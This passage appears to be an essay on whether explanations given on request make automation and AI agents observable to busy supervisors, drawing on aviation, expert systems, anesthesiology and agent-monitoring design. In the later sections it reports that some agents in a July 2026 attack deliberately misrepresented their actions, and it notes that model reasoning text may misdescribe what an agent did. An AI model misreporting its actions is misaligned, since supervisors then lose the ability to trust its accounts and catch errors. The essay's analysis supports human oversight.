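2. People ask for an explanation only when they suspect that something is wrong.
3. Before an automation surprise, they suspect nothing.
4. An explanation on request therefore cannot reveal the surprise before it happens.

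The opening premise is true by definition. The claim that people ask only when they are suspicious has exceptions, because people also ask out of curiosity. On a quiet stretch of a flight, a pilot might ask why the computer chose a particular point to begin the descent, and discover that it is still using the old cruise altitude. But she would have found the error by luck, and people are least likely to ask idle questions when busy. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", by which people have more to monitor, communicate and think about when trouble worsens or the pace of work increases.

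The claim that people suspect nothing before a surprise has exceptions too. Woods and Sarter note that when people work in view of each other, a supervisor may see a partner working harder than usual and ask what the difficulty is. A gauge showing an autopilot's control effort could prompt the same question. An explanation on request would then be useful, but the gauge would have alerted the supervisor.

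The argument also doesn't count against explanations after a surprise. One of the questions pilots asked, "Why did it do this?", is a request for an explanation. The crew that forgot to update its cruise altitude lost 90 knots of airspeed while working out why the aircraft was not descending, and a correct answer within a few seconds could have saved much of that time.

An explanation given on request may sometimes reveal a surprise early, but supervisors cannot rely on this when they have no reason to ask.

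### Can routine questions replace suspicion?

An organization could require people to ask questions on a schedule, whether or not they suspected a problem. Pilots already use checklists this way. A crew might ask the automation every ten minutes what it was doing and what it would do next.

Suppose an answer could reveal a problem up to four minutes before the aircraft behaves oddly. A crew that asks a question every ten minutes has a 40 percent chance of asking one within those four minutes. A crew that asks every four minutes would always catch the problem, provided it understood the answer. The Strasbourg descent lasted about 43 seconds, so a crew asking every ten minutes would have had a 7 percent chance of asking in time.

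Asking more often has a drawback. If real trouble occurs on one two-hour flight in 1,000, a crew that asks every four minutes asks 30,000 questions for each problem it catches. Asking every ten minutes doesn't improve the ratio, because the crew also catches fewer problems. After hundreds of flights with the same reassuring answer, many pilots would stop reading it carefully. Woods and Sarter found that telling pilots to call out mode changes seldom helps, which is a reason to expect this.

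The wording of the question matters as much as its timing. At Bangalore, an answer naming OPEN DESCENT would have been correct, but the pilot's display already showed that name. A much better question would have been "What will happen to our height above the glidepath?", but the pilot would have had to think of asking it.

A crew could instead ask a general question, such as "Is anything unusual?" The software then has to judge what is unusual in context. But software that can judge this well can usually report it without being asked, so asking mostly adds delay. Asking software can also fail in the same way as asking a person. The first officer in the simulated fuel leak, for example, said he was having no trouble.

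General questions are more useful when the software has only weak evidence of an error. If it estimates a 5 percent chance that an entry is wrong, that may be too low to justify interrupting the crew but high enough to mention when they stop to review the descent and ask a routine question about possible problems.

Routine questions also work well for long-lasting errors that designers can identify in advance. Asking about the planned cruise altitude whenever air traffic control assigned a new one would probably have caught the crew's outdated entry long before the descent was due. Routine questions help much less with brief or unfamiliar problems.

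### Expert systems that justified their answers

Explanations on request were already common in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosis. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a session with a hypothetical expert system. The user starts the program, which determines what data it needs, prompts the user for it, and then produces a solution. The user may request an explanation, usually a justification of the solution, before accepting or overriding it.

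By the time the program gives an explanation, it has already chosen which facts to collect. An explanation based on those facts may not reveal an important one that the program never requested. Until then, the user has mostly been gathering data for the program, a role that Woods described as an interface between the program and its environment.

Woods also worried about how users would respond to the solution, since they were responsible for the outcome but could in practice only accept or reject the program's answer. Some might find reasons to reject every answer, while others might never override the program because the penalty for wrongly overriding it was too high. He quoted a 1984 description of software for laying out integrated circuits, which could do nearly the whole job but leave five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the layout did not know why the program had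 put anything where it did, and had to rethink the problem from the start.

To use an explanation as a check, a user needs some sense of when to doubt the answer. Woods asked whether people could tell by noticing that an answer looked odd for the type of problem, or by remembering that the program usually failed in similar situations. He thought researchers knew very little about how well people filtered another decision maker's solutions. Users could work out their own answer first and compare the two, but that would mean doing the whole task twice. He also expected people to lose the skill needed for filtering if they stopped practicing the task.

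Some companies had commercial reasons to explain less. Woods had heard developers worry that a series of explanations, each listing the rules behind an answer, would help competitors build a similar product. Others dismissed good explanations because a user might become skilled enough from them to leave and compete with the company.

The explanations often suited developers better than users. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) reviewed the early approach, in which a program presented an edited trace of the steps it took to reach its conclusion. The trace helped people debug the program's rules but was of limited value to most users. For example, a technician may want to know why the program ruled out a loose connection, but a list of the rules that led to "faulty relay" may not contain the answer. By 1989, researchers were trying to make explanation part of a dialogue, so that users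 could work out with the program what needed explaining.

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied real technicians working with an expert system. Unlike a pilot who has missed a mode change, such technicians start the session knowing that a device is faulty, so they already have a reason to ask questions. Research on expert systems can therefore show whether requested explanations help with a diagnosis, but it is poor evidence about whether they would alert someone who thinks that nothing is wrong.

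### How anesthesiologists keep each other informed

People who work together often explain things before anyone asks. In their 1994 report *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, Johannesen, Cook and Woods studied how anesthesiologists cooperated during brain surgery and compared this with the use of an AI system that supplied diagnoses and explanations. They looked especially at how practitioners helped one another keep up with the patient's condition and the team's progress in working out a problem.

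Klein and colleagues describe an exchange during an operation to clip an aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery, in a patient's brain. During a quiet phase, the senior anesthesiologist left to check on someone else. The heart rate of the patient in surgery then fell, and the resident anesthesiologist acted to correct it and paged his senior colleague. The correction overshot, so the heart was beating too fast by the time the senior anesthesiologist returned. He glanced at the monitors as he came in and remarked that the patient was "nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was fast. The resident answered that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", meaning slow.

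The monitors correctly showed a fast heartbeat, but it was a side effect of treating the original problem. The attending did not ask whether the heart had been slow earlier, and might not have thought to. His remark only invited a comment, and the resident's short reply supplied the history that explained the fast heartbeat. The two could then work together on why the heart had slowed.

The page mattered even more because the attending was away and had no way to suspect a problem. Klein and colleagues write that team members update a teammate about changes that happened out of that person's view or while that person was busy. They also expect the sender of a signal to judge whether the recipient can be interrupted. If a system gives explanations only on request, the person who missed the change has to find out about it by asking.

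Klein and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Herbert Clark, say that a message advances joint work only if its recipient attends to it, perceives its contents, understands them and acts on them. Paging someone gets their attention, while an explanation given on request mostly helps with understanding, and only if the person is already paying attention.

A machine might use the same scheme to check that it has informed someone. According to Klein and colleagues, a response at a later stage is evidence that the earlier stages succeeded. An operator who replies that she will open the alternative path to reservoir H has evidently understood the problem, whereas one who only clicks to open a panel may not have read what is inside.

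The operating-room exchange is only one example, so it cannot show how often teams communicate this well. The two doctors also needed only a few words because they shared years of training. A machine that volunteered equally brief comments would need information about what its user had seen and already understood. Current language models can write comments that brief, but their records may not include the conversations and events that would provide this information.

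### What requests do better

People who request explanations can choose when to read them and how much to read. A pilot can finish a radio call before asking why the autopilot has changed mode. In the 2025 transparency experiment, constant explanations raised the Army aviators' workload. A panel that stayed closed until they opened it would have taken much less of their attention.

A question also indicates what the user needs. Suppose an operator sees that the flow to reservoir H is low. She might want to know why valve X closed, when it will open, or why the software did not switch to the alternative path. A display that answered all three before she asked would be crowded, and the answer she wanted might still be missing. The importance of data depends on context, and one advantage of waiting for a question, rather than guessing what to display, is that the operator can supply some of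 that context herself.

Woods cites studies of human advisers that support giving the user this control. James Alty and Michael Coombs found that in unsatisfactory sessions the adviser kept strong control. He asked for specific facts, thought about them and offered a solution, but said little about how he had reached it. The expert system session closely resembles this pattern. An adviser who let the client ask questions along the way would reveal more of the reasoning while there was still time to correct it.

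Nolan, who recommends summaries with details that operators can open, also wants automated systems to explain why they take each action and to make their limitations clear. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, but it rightly aims to help operators build an accurate mental model before a failure as well as during one.

These advantages are greatest once someone is investigating. An explanation on request may then be better than any permanent display, but it cannot show her beforehand that there is something to investigate.

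### Plans, progress lines and folded reasoning

Software for supervising AI agents often combines several kinds of explanation. The agent may write a plan before it starts, then a short line of text about each step, with its longer reasoning hidden until the user clicks a button. The plan and the progress lines appear without a request, so the argument from suspicion applies only to the hidden reasoning.

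The agent that spends 200 steps preparing a sales report and opens last year's file at step 12 might plan to open the sales figures, calculate the totals and write the report. This plan fits the wrong file as well as the right one, so a supervisor who approved it would have no reason to worry. The plan also falls short of what Christoffersen and Woods ask for, because it lists the agent's next actions without relating them to the state of its work, including which year the file covers.

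A progress line such as "Reading sales_2025" would contain the error, but it would be one of 200 lines. If the supervisor opened the reasoning for ten steps at random, she would have a 5 percent chance of picking step 12. Even then, she would have to recognize the mistake, and the reasoning might describe the file as the latest sales data.

The software could instead compare the year in the request with the year in the file and show a short message when they differ. The supervisor would not have to think of the comparison, but the designer would, unless the software could infer that the two years should match. A language model could probably do this in an easy case, but it would be less likely to catch an error that depended on an unwritten agreement between the supervisor and her manager.

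Researchers who test such designs should record how often people open the folded reasoning, and at which steps. An overall rate is hard to interpret. Suppose supervisors in a trial open it at 5 percent of ordinary steps. If they also open it at about 5 percent of the steps where the agent goes wrong, they are choosing almost blindly, and the button does little to reveal errors. If they open it at 60 percent of those steps, something visible must have made them suspicious. The researchers would then need to identify that cue, because the system's observability would depend on it.

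As in any trial of observability, the supervisors would also need another task, because without one they would open far more explanations than they do during normal work.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can misstate what the system did. The trace from an old expert system recorded the rules that the program had applied. A language model instead generates its reasoning text, which may leave out what influenced an action or describe the action wrongly.

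The records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show that the agents were often open about what they were doing, but some deliberately misrepresented their actions. These agents were too unusual to show how common such misrepresentation is among agents in general, but a supervisor cannot treat an agent's account as a neutral record.

A false explanation may do the most harm to someone who was right to be suspicious. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agent has made a serious mistake, and asks it to explain. Agents that have made no such mistake give a reassuring answer 95 percent of the time. If agents that have made one give a reassuring answer only 5 percent of the time, that answer should lower her estimate to about 1 percent. If they give one 40 percent of the time, it should lower her estimate only to about 10 percent. A supervisor who assumed the rate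 was 5 percent when it was really 40 percent would stop investigating much too soon.

Woods advised people to treat an expert system's output as evidence or testimony to weigh, rather than a solution to accept or reject. An explanation is easier to weigh if its statements link to things the supervisor can check. For example, if an agent says "I used the current sales figures," a link to the file it opened, taken from a record it cannot change, lets her check the year of the figures herself.

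### Which combinations are observable

The most promising mixed design sends a signal without being asked, then gives detail on request. The anesthesiologists worked this way, with a page followed by a brief conversation. Whether such a design passes the critical test depends on what the signal conveys.

| Design | What a busy supervisor learns without asking | Does it help her notice the unexpected? |
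|---|---|---|
| A "why?" button | Nothing about the present situation | No |
| An icon that appears after every action, with an explanation behind it | The system has acted | Rarely, because most actions are routine |
| An alert for conditions that she chose beforehand | One of those conditions has occurred | Only for problems she already had in mind |
| A short message about a departure from what she intended, with detail on request | What has changed and why it may matter | Yes, if the system has a suitable idea of what she intended |

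Alerts that users set up for themselves answer questions the users asked earlier. They are easy to mistake for observability because nobody has to ask a question when they arrive. An alert for when reservoir H falls below half full is valuable to the operator who requested it, but by Woods and colleagues' standard it isn't observability, because it shows her only what she asked for.

When the simulated runway change deleted the pilots' altitude limits, they had no reason to ask whether the limits were still there. A better signal might be a short message that the change had removed three altitude limits, which would have given them the information they needed. A pilot who wanted the details could then open a list of the limits and restore them, and the ability to restore them would add directability.

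The signal also has to be selective. In 1985, Woods and Robert Sorkin analyzed an automated monitor and a person as two decision makers in series, where the monitor raises alerts and the person examines the evidence. They found that the pair could do better or worse than the monitor alone, depending largely on how readily the monitor raised alerts and on the person's workload and strategy. Even a monitor that distinguishes trouble from normal operation well can give alerts of little value if its threshold is badly set.

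For example, suppose that 1 percent of an agent's tasks go seriously wrong. With a low threshold, the monitor flags 95 percent of these tasks and 10 percent of the others, so only about 9 percent of its alerts are real. With a higher threshold, it flags 73 percent of the bad tasks and 1 percent of the others, and about 42 percent of its alerts are real. If supervisors open the details of 30 percent of alerts at the low threshold, they examine less than 30 percent of the bad tasks. If they open 90 percent at the higher threshold, they examine about 66 percent of the bad tasks.

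The opening rates are invented, and they would matter less if the alert itself contained the important fact, because a supervisor could then learn it without opening anything. For the sales report, the message could be "This file covers 2025, but the request was for 2026", with the agent's reasoning and a link to the file underneath. This would make the error observable to a supervisor who glanced at the message. But if the agent had chosen a file for the right year that the sales team had privately abandoned, the software might have nothing to compare it with, and the supervisor would again have to suspect a problem before she asked.
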